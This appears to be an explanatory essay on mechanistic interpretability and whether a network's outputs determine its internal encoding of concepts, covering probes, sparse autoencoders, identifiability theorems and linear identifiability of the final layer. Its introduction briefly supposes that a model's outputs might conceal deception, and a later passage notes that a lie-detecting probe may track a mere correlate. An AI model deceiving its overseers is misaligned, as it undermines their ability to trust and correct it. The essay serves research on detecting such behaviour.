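# Can mechanistic interpretability succeed if neural networks are free to encode concepts in many ways?

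## What interpretability looks for, and why the form of the encoding matters

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the computation inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. In behavioural testing, researchers give the network inputs and record only what comes out. In mechanistic work, they examine the numbers the network computes in between to find out which carry meaningful information and how later steps use it. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. A model's outputs might conceal deception, and behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists both as cases that call for evidence from inside the model.

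Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, but it puts no direct pressure on the intermediate numbers to be tidy or to mean anything to a person. Many different internal arrangements could give the same outputs. If networks have a lot of this freedom, a researcher who works out how one of them stores some piece of information may have described an arrangement that arose by chance in one training run.

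### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, so researchers can describe activations geometrically. A neuron is one position in the list, and so one axis of the space. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.6 of one and 0.8 of another. To measure how strongly an activation *h* points along a direction *v*, researchers take the dot product *v*·*h*, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

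Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token and passes through 42 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from one token to another. The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each number, and compresses the result back to the original size.

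### Detecting a concept and intervening on it

A concept is a property of the input or task that a person can name, such as "this text is French". A feature is whatever in the activations represents the concept and takes part in the computation. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts the presence of the concept and is causally relevant to it, so finding one takes two kinds of experiment.

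The first step is detection, in which a researcher runs the model on French and English sentences, records the activations at some layer, and looks for a difference. The crudest method is to subtract the average English activation from the average French one. Another is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and outputs "French" when the sum is high enough. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether the network uses it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model's refusals of harmful requests. Activations at one layer may predict refusal very well because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that influences both those activations and the refusal.

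Researchers therefore change the activation partway through the computation, let the network finish, and watch the output. Ablation removes a direction *v* of length one by replacing *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction to *h*, and it works well for controlling which language a model answers in. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov et al., 2026) compared several ways of forcing a model to answer in a chosen language, scoring each on whether the language was right and whether the answer stayed on topic. For most of the languages tested, adding the plain difference of averages to the residual stream beat intervening on single neurons, several more elaborate ways of choosing a direction, and asking for the language in the prompt.

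### Three hypotheses about the encoding

These methods rely on assumptions about how activations encode a concept. A difference of averages is a direction, so it can only find what a direction can represent. Researchers have worked with three broad hypotheses about the form of the encoding.

The simplest possibility is that concepts line up with neurons. There is reason to expect this inside an MLP, which applies a function to each number in its hidden layer separately (a common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero). Rotating the axes before applying the function would change the result, so the architecture makes those axes special, and researchers call them a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such operation, so nothing obvious ties its features to its axes.

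*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the neuron axes matter in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The task was grammatical agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". The researchers ranked components by their estimated influence on that preference, kept the top ones, froze the rest at their average values, and checked whether the preference survived. The circuit needed to preserve it was about 100 times smaller when the components were neurons in the MLP's hidden list than when they were the MLP's outputs, where the axes have no special status. With a better ranking method, some 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the neuron axes matter, but the task was simple and templated, and 200 neurons for one point of grammar is still far from one neuron per concept.

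Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept may lie along any direction, not only along an axis, and an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength. The idea goes back to the discovery that in some models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The pattern is less regular than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogies of this kind but under 30% on a larger benchmark. Still, researchers have found many linear representations, including a direction that leads from English words to their French counterparts.

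The result of a linear probe depends heavily on which concept researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The model did encode the board linearly, even though the first probes, which used a different description of the board, suggested otherwise.

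The hypothesis also varies in strength, and Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguished two versions in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). As Lee and colleagues put it, following Smith, the strong version holds that all features a network uses are directions, and the weak version holds that some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, while the weak one is nearly impossible to refute. Success with one concept in one model is also little evidence about other concepts or models.

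The counterexamples motivate the non-linear hypothesis, which holds that at least some features are curved or scattered. Lee and colleagues list circles for the days of the week, spirals for numbers that a model is adding, and, in an older type of network, concentric shells for a token's position in the sequence. A version of the linear hypothesis that allows planes as well as lines can include the circle, because a circle lies in a flat plane. The shells are harder to accommodate because they differ in their distance from the centre. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) adds evidence from models' numerical predictions, which lie along substantially curved surfaces. Whether the same holds for ordinary language is an open question. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) offers a compromise in which an activation is still a sum of parts, but each part comes from its own shape, and only some of the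 shapes are straight rays.

A tool that returns only straight directions will do so even when the real feature is a curve. The researcher then gets several plausible directions and no warning that they are all parts of the same feature.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even if every feature were a direction, finding them all would be hard, because there may be more features than the space has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions exactly at right angles to one another, but in high dimensions it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This works because few concepts are present at once. In an example from *How to track your tangent space*, the word "Paris" may evoke France, capital cities and art,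 but hardly baseball, so a slight overlap between the directions for art and baseball does little harm. Under superposition, a single neuron takes part in representing many unrelated concepts, and researchers do observe this. Barez and colleagues caution that this observation does not prove superposition, since neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

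The standard tool for separating superposed features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large list of vectors called its dictionary. For each activation *h*, the SAE computes a strength for every vector. Most of these strengths are zero, and together they form the sparse code *z*. Multiplying the vectors by their strengths and adding the results gives the reconstruction *ĥ*. Training minimises the squared error |*h* − *ĥ*|², and the classic version adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which encourages the SAE to use few vectors for each activation. Each vector, together with its strength, is called a latent. A latent is a candidate feature, and further tests are needed to determine whether it is one.

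Latents do well in such tests when the concept is the language of a text. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared latent activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, picked out the latents that differed most, and increased the activation of just one of them at one layer. This changed the language of the model's continuation in up to 90% of cases. Given the opening "Artificial intelligence is important because", the steered Gemma model continued in fluent French.

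In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) collected the latents that fired on all 100 sentences in a language, then discarded those that also fired on strings of random tokens, since such latents respond to punctuation, spacing and the like. Typically fewer than five per language remained in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest latent for each language fired on that language and hardly at all on others. Ablating the top two at a layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language but barely affected its predictions in others. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng and colleagues (2025) had found similar selectivity, but also that removing several French latents together hurt the model's performance in French more than their separate effects would suggest.

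English is an exception. Wong and colleagues found few English latents, and ablating them changed almost nothing. They guess that English is so entangled with the model's general concepts that it is spread over many latents. So even for the concept on which linear methods perform best, the encoding may differ between languages.

### The multiplicity argument

Results like these suggest that networks encode at least some concepts in a definite and fairly legible way. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, machine-learning researcher Suraj Srinivas argues that interpretability researchers aren't justified in relying on this. Training fixes a model's outputs, but these researchers study its internals. One can apply a complicated invertible transformation to the internals and undo it in the next step. The model then behaves exactly as before, but its activations are unintelligible.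 Srinivas considers this obvious and fairly well known, and cites a post from more than two years earlier on whether mechanistic interpretability is feasible at all.

As a toy example, suppose a layer produces two numbers, *h* = (*f*, *g*), where *f* measures how French a text is and *g* how formal, and the next layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*. Now change the first layer so that it produces (*f* + *g*, *g*), and change *W* so that it first subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers *f*. The network's outputs stay the same, but its encoding of the two concepts changes. Making a text more formal used to move the activation at a right angle to the Frenchness direction, and now moves it at 45 degrees. Adding to the first number alone still makes the text more French, but measuring how French it is now requires subtracting the second number from the first.

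In this example the features are still straight lines. A non-linear transformation would bend them, but the network could use one only if the next layer could undo the bending, which a layer of limited power often cannot do. Functions like ReLU also rule out many transformations. Networks therefore have some freedom in how they encode concepts, but how much has to be worked out for each architecture.

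Srinivas considers the reply that privileged bases and linear representations limit this freedom in practice, but calls them "accidental structure" that one cannot safely rely on. This seems too quick. Nobody designed Llama to give French its own direction, but training may still produce that kind of regularity every time. Whether it does is an empirical question. To avoid depending on the answer, Srinivas proposes constraining models during training, for instance to be smooth, so that their internals are legible by design.

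### Three sources of non-uniqueness

Srinivas's argument concerns many encodings of one function, meaning different networks, or different settings of one network's weights, that give the same outputs with different activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives a rule from it. If re-encoding the internals changes a measured quantity but not what the model computes, that quantity is a fact about the particular encoding and not about the model's function. The angle between French and formal in the toy case is one such quantity. The paper also gives a real example from attention, which compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another by their dot product. In the standard design, one can stretch all the queries and shrink all the keys by the same factor without changing the model's outputs, so the length of a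 query vector by itself is not a fact about the model's function.

Researchers usually study one particular network with fixed weights and activations, so the other networks that could compute the same function matter much less when explaining it. But fixed activations can still be decomposed in many ways. If a dictionary *D* and a code *z* rebuild an activation as *Dz*, then for any invertible matrix *B*, the dictionary *DB* and the code *B*⁻¹*z* rebuild it equally well. SAEs favor codes with few active latents, which excludes most of these alternatives because mixing latents usually makes more of them active. Yao and colleagues note that this does not in general exclude them all, and SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points do learn different dictionaries.

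Finally, many explanations can pass the same test. Suppose the test is whether an intervention makes the model write French. A difference of averages, a single well-chosen latent, and the combination of latents that Wong and colleagues use for steering all pass. These may be different vectors, yet each could be described as the model's representation of French. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a direction that switches refusal on and off may be only one of several structures in the network involved in refusal. Joshi and colleagues extend the warning to circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a behaviour. If ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, that shows the ablation has an effect, but not that the behaviour is located in that circuit and nowhere else.

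All these cases lack identifiability. A feature or explanation is identifiable if the available evidence determines it except for harmless differences, such as the features' order, signs or scale.

### A strong aim and a weak aim

How much the form of the encoding matters depends on what one wants from interpretability. The strong aim is to find the features that the network itself uses. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* explains why a good description of the activations is not enough for this. A method that studies activations in isolation is likely to find patterns that help summarise their statistics (features of the activations) rather than the features that the model's own computations use (features of the model). For example, French text about France is common, so an SAE might well give it its own latent, even if every later layer handled the language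 and the topic separately.

The weak aim is to predict and steer behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a similar divide between an ambitious school of interpretability, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism, and a pragmatic one, which judges methods by how they perform on practical tasks. For someone who only wants answers in French, any vector that reliably produces them will do, even if two others would work as well. A probe meant to catch a model lying is a harder case. It is also judged by how well it predicts, but developers would rely on it in situations they had not been able to test. In those situations, it matters a great deal whether the probe detects something the network uses or something that merely accompanied lying in the test data.

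## How much a network's outputs determine about its internal encoding

The strong aim of interpretability is to find the features that the network itself uses. This is possible only if something singles those features out. The network's outputs are the obvious candidate, since training targets nothing else. How much the outputs determine about the features is partly a mathematical question, and it has a precise answer for some parts of a network.

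### Two ways to re-encode an activation

Suppose a layer produces the activation (3, 1) and the next layer applies the weights (2, −1), giving the dot product 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. If we rotate the activation by 45 degrees, to about (1.41, 2.83), and the weights by the same angle, to about (2.12, 0.71), the dot product is still 5. It depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, which rotating both together preserves. The rest of the network is therefore unaffected, even though both numbers in the activation have changed. A researcher who had documented what the first neuron responds to would have to redo that work.

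Any invertible matrix *A*, not just a rotation, can re-encode the activation *h* as *Ah*, as long as the weights are multiplied by the transpose of *A*⁻¹ to compensate. In the earlier example, a re-encoding of this kind tilted the direction for formal text towards the one for French.

With a curved re-encoding, changing the weights may not be enough to recover the same output. Suppose the activation (*a*, *b*) is stored as (*a*, *b* + *a*²), so that (3, 1) becomes (3, 10). No information is lost, since subtracting *a*² from the second number recovers *b*. But the old weights now give 2·3 − 10 = −4 instead of 5, and no other fixed weights give 2*a* − *b* for every input. The second weight has to be −1 to produce the −*b*, but this also introduces −*a*², which no fixed multiple of *a* can cancel for every *a*. Computing 2*a* − *b* for every input now requires a non-linear reader that can square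 the first number.

A deep network could implement such a reader. The sum ReLU(*a*) + 2·ReLU(*a* − 1) + 2·ReLU(*a* − 2) equals *a*² when *a* is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and between those values it is too high by at most 0.25. So three neurons can write the curved code and three more can undo it, approximately and over a limited range. In this example the network gains nothing from the extra neurons, so there is little reason to expect training to produce such a code. The extra neurons could be worthwhile where a curve is useful, as the circle for the days of the week may be.

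Whether a code counts as curved also depends on the inputs. If *a* is always 0 or 1, then *a*² equals *a*, so on every activation that occurs the curved code equals (*a*, *b* + *a*), which a linear reader can decode.

### Which re-encodings a transformer allows

A transformer's architecture permits different re-encodings in different places. In many current models, each layer reads the residual stream through a step called RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating an activation doesn't change its root mean square, so once the step's learned scaling factors have been moved into the neighbouring weights, rotating the step's input rotates its output in the same way. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, describes the resulting symmetry. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but only if the token embeddings,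 every layer and the output head all use the same rotation, because they all write to or read from the stream.

Tilting one direction in the residual stream towards another lengthens some activations and shortens others, so RMSNorm would divide them by the wrong amount. The choice of axes is still arbitrary, but linear re-encodings that leave the network's outputs exactly unchanged can't alter the lengths of activations or the angles between them.

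An attention head takes a weighted average of "value" vectors from different tokens and multiplies it by an output matrix. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that, because both steps are linear, one can multiply the value vectors by any invertible matrix and cancel it in the output matrix without changing the head's output. So the output doesn't determine even the angles between value vectors.

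Queries and keys would have the same freedom, but many models use rotary position embedding, which turns each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, two entries at a time. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that a further rotation leaves the model's outputs unchanged only if it also turns each pair of entries separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. The paper looks for rotations that make a model easier to store at low precision, so engineers already re-encode working models for reasons unrelated to what the activations mean.

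Even the change of scale mentioned earlier, which multiplies a head's queries by some factor and divides its keys by the same factor, can mislead some methods. If the factor is 10, the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight, become ten times smaller for the query weights and ten times larger for the key weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this can change a ranking of heads by gradient size.

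ReLU layers allow much less freedom to re-encode. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering the neurons does preserve the network's outputs, as does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

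In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights, up to reordering and rescaling the hidden neurons. The number of independent ways to vary the function is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

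In that region, the input-output behaviour reveals every neuron, which is surprising if you expect the inside of a network to be arbitrary. But the theorem only guarantees that such a region exists. Grillo and Montúfar also found regions where further redundancy remains even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. For three-layer networks, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of weight settings that the function determines. With ten neurons in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs, the bound is about 99%.

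The same paper shows that the guarantee can fail when one adds layers. It constructs three layers in which the function computed by either adjacent pair determines that pair, but the function computed by all three does not determine all three. The third layer's inputs are so limited in range that its ReLUs never switch off. A ReLU that is always on passes its input along unchanged, so it no longer blocks linear re-encodings. The neuron axes are therefore special only to the extent that the neurons switch on and off on the inputs the network receives.

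The MLPs in Llama models behave similarly to plain ReLU networks. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients*, one can rescale their individual neurons without changing the output, but *GaugeQuant* found that one cannot absorb a rotation of their hidden activations into the weights. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits in Llama are much smaller when the components are MLP neurons.

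### Two impossibility theorems

These symmetries are a fairly mild problem when we study one trained network. Many feature-finding methods, however, ignore the network's weights and look for structure in a large collection of activations. Statisticians have studied this much harder problem for decades as independent component analysis (ICA). In ICA, some hidden quantities vary independently of one another, an unknown "mixing function" turns them into the data, and the task is to recover them from the data alone. For interpretability, the data are the activations, the hidden quantities are the concepts, and the mixing function is the network's encoding.

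When the mixing is linear, the task is usually solvable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of four recordings that each contain a different mixture of the same four signals. The signals can be recovered if they do not follow bell curves (normal distributions), because a mixture of independent quantities is closer to a bell curve than its ingredients are. The directions along which the data are least bell-shaped therefore give the original signals, up to order, sign and scale. If the signals do follow bell curves, they cannot be recovered, because the rescaled data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and every rotation of a correct answer fits equally well.

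Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that this fails when the mixing can be any non-linear function, because there are then always infinitely many solutions. Their argument uses a construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Darmois in 1952. For example, suppose the data are people's heights and weights. Let the first hidden quantity be height, and the second be each person's weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so the percentile is independent of height, and the two numbers together determine the person's weight.

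That analysis could equally have started with weight and used height percentiles, or started with height plus weight. Each choice gives two independent quantities that reproduce the data perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about "disentangled" representations, in which each number tracks one factor, such as an object's size or position. Any set of independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. If the factors follow bell curves, rotating them is enough. Otherwise, one can convert each factor to a bell curve, rotate, and convert back.

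Suppose one program draws pictures from two factors, size and position. Another starts from two factors that each mix size and position, and unscrambles them internally before drawing. Both programs produce the same pictures equally often, so the pictures alone can't show which program made them. If the second program made them, a method that neatly separates size from position has mixed up the two true factors.

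Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods in use at the time. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven sets of images with known factors, six strengths of each method's main setting and 50 random seeds. The choice of method mattered less than the seed and the settings. They also found no way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors. These were small models of simple images, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but they are a reason to worry about trusting a single run of an unsupervised method.

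Joshi and colleagues cite both theorems as proof that unsupervised methods such as SAEs can't recover the true concepts without additional structure. Both theorems assume that the factors are independent, which makes the task easier than it really is. Concepts in text aren't independent, since French text is more often about France than English text is.

### What extra information restores uniqueness

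The theorems rule out recovering the latent variables from the data alone when the mixing function is unrestricted. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Much of the later work on ICA is about which kinds of structure make recovery possible.

Labels on the data can help make the hidden quantities recoverable. Suppose each text is labeled with its source, such as a newspaper, a chat room or a court. French and formal writing are more common in some sources than in others, but suppose they vary independently within each source. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) uses this kind of side information to recover the hidden quantities. The labels needn't name the concepts, as long as they change how the concepts are distributed.

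Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that, with several sources, a false solution would have to produce independent quantities within every source at once. Their proof sketch starts from the log-probability of an activation, which contains a complicated term for how much the unknown mixing function stretches space around it. This term is the same for every source, so it cancels when one subtracts the log-probability under one source from that under another. If there are more sources than dimensions, and the sources differ enough, these differences give a solvable set of linear equations. The solution recovers each hidden quantity up to order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, change of scale. When the data form a time series, the dependence of each quantity on its own past can help rule out false solutions in a similar way.

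Interventions that change some concepts and leave others alone also provide information, because the pattern of changes shows which parts of the activation belong together. For example, Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but it can't separate concepts that always change together in the data. If sentiment and topic always do, it finds one quantity that combines them.

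One can also restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that in two dimensions the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing preserves angles. Choosing a good restriction is hard. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that if the mixing must also preserve all small distances, the only functions left are rotations, reflections and shifts, and the problem is no longer non-linear. A more promising restriction is sparsity, for example that each hidden quantity affects only a few of the observed ones. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) states that narrowing the range of possible answers generally requires stronger assumptions.

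Seen this way, the linear representation hypothesis restricts the mixing function. If it held for all concepts, interpretability would move from the impossible case to the solvable one. But the classical solution assumes as many hidden quantities as dimensions, and under superposition a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions. SAEs therefore also rely on sparsity, which may or may not be enough.

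Interpretability researchers have more information than the theorems assume. They have labels for many concepts, and they can write pairs of prompts and intervene on the network. They can also learn a surprising amount about one layer from the network's outputs.

### Why the outputs determine the last layer up to a linear map

The last step of a language model turns an activation into probabilities for the next token. The model stores an output vector *u*(*y*) for every token *y* in its vocabulary. Given a text *x*, it takes the dot product of its final activation *h*(*x*) with each output vector and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

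*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*h*(*x*)·*u*(*y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the sum of exp(*h*(*x*)·*u*(*y*′)) over all tokens *y*′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form always give the same probabilities, their final activations differ only by a linear map, provided the output vectors are varied enough. The proof is short. Take two tokens, *a* and *b*, and subtract their log-probabilities. The sum *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels:

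log *p*(*a* | *x*) − log *p*(*b* | *x*) = *h*(*x*)·(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))

This is the same trick as in the proof about labels, where the unknown stretching term cancelled. Now let a second model, with activations *h*′ and output vectors *u*′, give identical probabilities. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right sides must be equal too:

*h*(*x*)·(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) = *h*′(*x*)·(*u*′(*a*) − *u*′(*b*))

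Each pair of tokens gives one equation, so if the activations have *d* dimensions, *d* pairs give *d* equations. Let the columns of *L* be the first model's difference vectors for these pairs, and let the columns of *L*′ be the second model's. Together, the equations are *L*ᵀ*h*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*h*′(*x*). If both matrices are invertible, then *h*′(*x*) = *A h*(*x*), where *A* = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ. The matrix *A* depends only on the output vectors, so it is the same for every text.

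Using the earlier numbers, suppose the first model's final activation is (3, 1) and two of its difference vectors are (2, −1) and (1, 1). The log-probability differences are then 5 and 4. If the second model's difference vectors for the same tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activation must be (5, 4) to give the same differences. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1) converts (3, 1) into (5, 4), and it also converts every other activation of the first model into the second model's. The curved code (*a*, *b* + *a*²) isn't possible in this layer because softmax receives only dot products and cannot subtract the square.

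The requirement that *L* and *L*′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It can hold only if there are at least *d* + 1 tokens and their output vectors do not all lie in a flat space of fewer than *d* dimensions. Language models easily have enough tokens. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions.

A linear map preserves much of what interpretability researchers look for, since it keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. If a linear probe can separate French from English activations in one model, a probe adjusted for the map can do so in the other. But the map can change angles, lengths and the role of any single neuron. The outputs therefore cannot determine, even in the last layer, whether the directions for concepts such as French and formality are at right angles.

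### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

The proof requires the diversity condition and two models with the same number of dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements. Part of a final activation may have no effect on the output. If no difference between output vectors has a component along some direction, the activation can take any value along that direction without changing any probability. Two equivalent models may therefore differ arbitrarily along it, even nonlinearly.

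Marconato and colleagues therefore project the activations and the output vectors onto the subspaces that affect the probabilities. They proved that two models give the same next-token probabilities exactly when these projected parts are related by suitable linear maps. They call the number of dimensions in these subspaces the effective complexity, so it is the same for all equivalent models, however many dimensions their activations have.

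They then asked which linear patterns carry over from one equivalent model to another, starting with relational linearity. For example, a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" might be followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" The model represents the question linearly if its activation after the text and question is a fixed linear function (plus a constant) of its activation after the text alone, at least in the part that affects the answer. A linear probe on the activation after the text alone can then predict how the model would answer the question.

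The paper's title refers to its theorem that, among models with the same next-token probabilities, either all have this property for a given question or none do. The same is true of the linear probes and linear subspaces that follow from the property. These results hold when the property involves only the part of the activation that affects the probabilities.

The paper's result on parallel vectors shows why a model's outputs determine some of its geometric patterns. In many models, the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the subspace that matters, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log of *p*("easy")/*p*("easiest") is a fixed multiple of the log of *p*("lucky")/*p*("luckiest") after every possible text. This condition depends only on output probabilities, so if it holds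 for one model, it holds for every model with the same outputs.

This partly answers Srinivas, who regards linear representations as accidental structure. The properties the theorem covers depend on the model's outputs, not on how one training run happened to arrange the computation, so scrambling the last layer without changing the outputs would preserve them.

The answer is partial because the theorem doesn't explain why language models have linear properties in the first place. It is equally consistent with all of the models having such a property and with none of them having it. It also doesn't explain why researchers regularly see parallel differences in plots of the full activations and output vectors, since it permits large distortions in the directions that don't affect the output. Marconato and colleagues conclude that these distortions must be small in practice. Either the models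 meet the diversity condition, in which case there are no such directions, or something about the architecture or the training procedure keeps the distortions small.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

All of these results assume that two models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, which no two separately trained language models do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly the same outputs even when their final activations are far from linearly related.

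They measured how much two models' outputs differed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and is closely tied to the loss that language models minimise in training. Their construction starts with a classifier whose output vectors all have the same length. Each input's activation is closest in direction to the output vector of its most likely label. A second classifier has the same arrangement but with labels swapped, so that different labels are neighbours. For well-chosen swaps, no linear map turns one set of activations into the other.

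Lengthening all the output vectors makes both classifiers more confident, until each gives nearly all the probability to the same label. They still disagree about which label comes second, but the second label's probability is so small that the disagreement adds little to the KL divergence between their outputs. In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity between the activations, on which 1 is a perfect match, stayed at about 0.001 throughout.

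The guarantee is lost because the proof derives the encoding from log-probability differences, which training constrains very little for unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This discrepancy adds very little to the KL divergence, but the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by almost 7.

Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have entirely different final activations. Strictly, this applies to data with a single correct label for each input. Ordinary text is less extreme because several continuations are often plausible, and their probabilities constrain the activations. Still, Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible and tens of thousands are not.

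They also looked for the effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The final activations had only two dimensions, so one can plot them. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their linear similarity was only 0.55.

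This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. The networks performed similarly, but their outputs were not close to equal (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1), and squeezing ten classes into two dimensions makes such rearrangements much more likely. The experiment still shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee a shared encoding.

Nielsen and colleagues then built a stricter measure of distance between outputs, which compares log-probabilities directly so that differences on unlikely labels also count. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their activations is at most 2*d*ε, where *d* is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. For a model with the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00014. Even the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to be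 useful. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to one another on the stricter measure and had more similar activations, so large models may have more similar activations than the bound guarantees.

### The layers before the last

The proof of linear identifiability works because softmax depends on the final activation only through dot products. Earlier activations pass through attention and MLPs first, which can undo many more transformations. A middle layer can therefore use the curved code that the proof rules out for the last layer, as long as some later layer devotes neurons to reversing it. This matters in practice because researchers do most of their probing, steering and SAE training on middle layers.

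Research on copying models from their outputs has found the same limit. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) studies a toy model in which an attacker can use the outputs to reconstruct the final activations up to a rotation. The attacker learns much less about the MLP just before them. They can learn what this MLP does to the inputs it actually receives, but not how many neurons it uses. For instance, adding two neurons with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights increases the width from 32 to 34 without changing any output, because the two neurons always cancel each other.

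Such a pair would also confuse someone who had full access to the network. Both neurons might respond reliably to French text, and ablating either one would change the output, because nothing would then cancel the other. Each neuron would pass the usual tests for a French feature, although together they contribute nothing to the output. Training is unlikely to produce a pair that cancels exactly, but partial cancellation would cause a milder form of the problem.

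Nielsen and colleagues described the identifiability of middle layers as an open problem. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) have since proved a result that covers these layers. It applies when every training run produces the same outputs and the layers between the activation and the output nearly preserve distances, so that two activations are about as far apart as the outputs they lead to. The activations of two runs then differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift, plus some error.

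The condition is demanding. If the later layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, the error is proportional to √(2*L* + *L*²). The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but they point out that several common training techniques push networks towards meeting it. Language models seem unlikely to meet it, because two texts with quite different meanings may have the same next word, and the later layers then have to bring together activations that were far apart.

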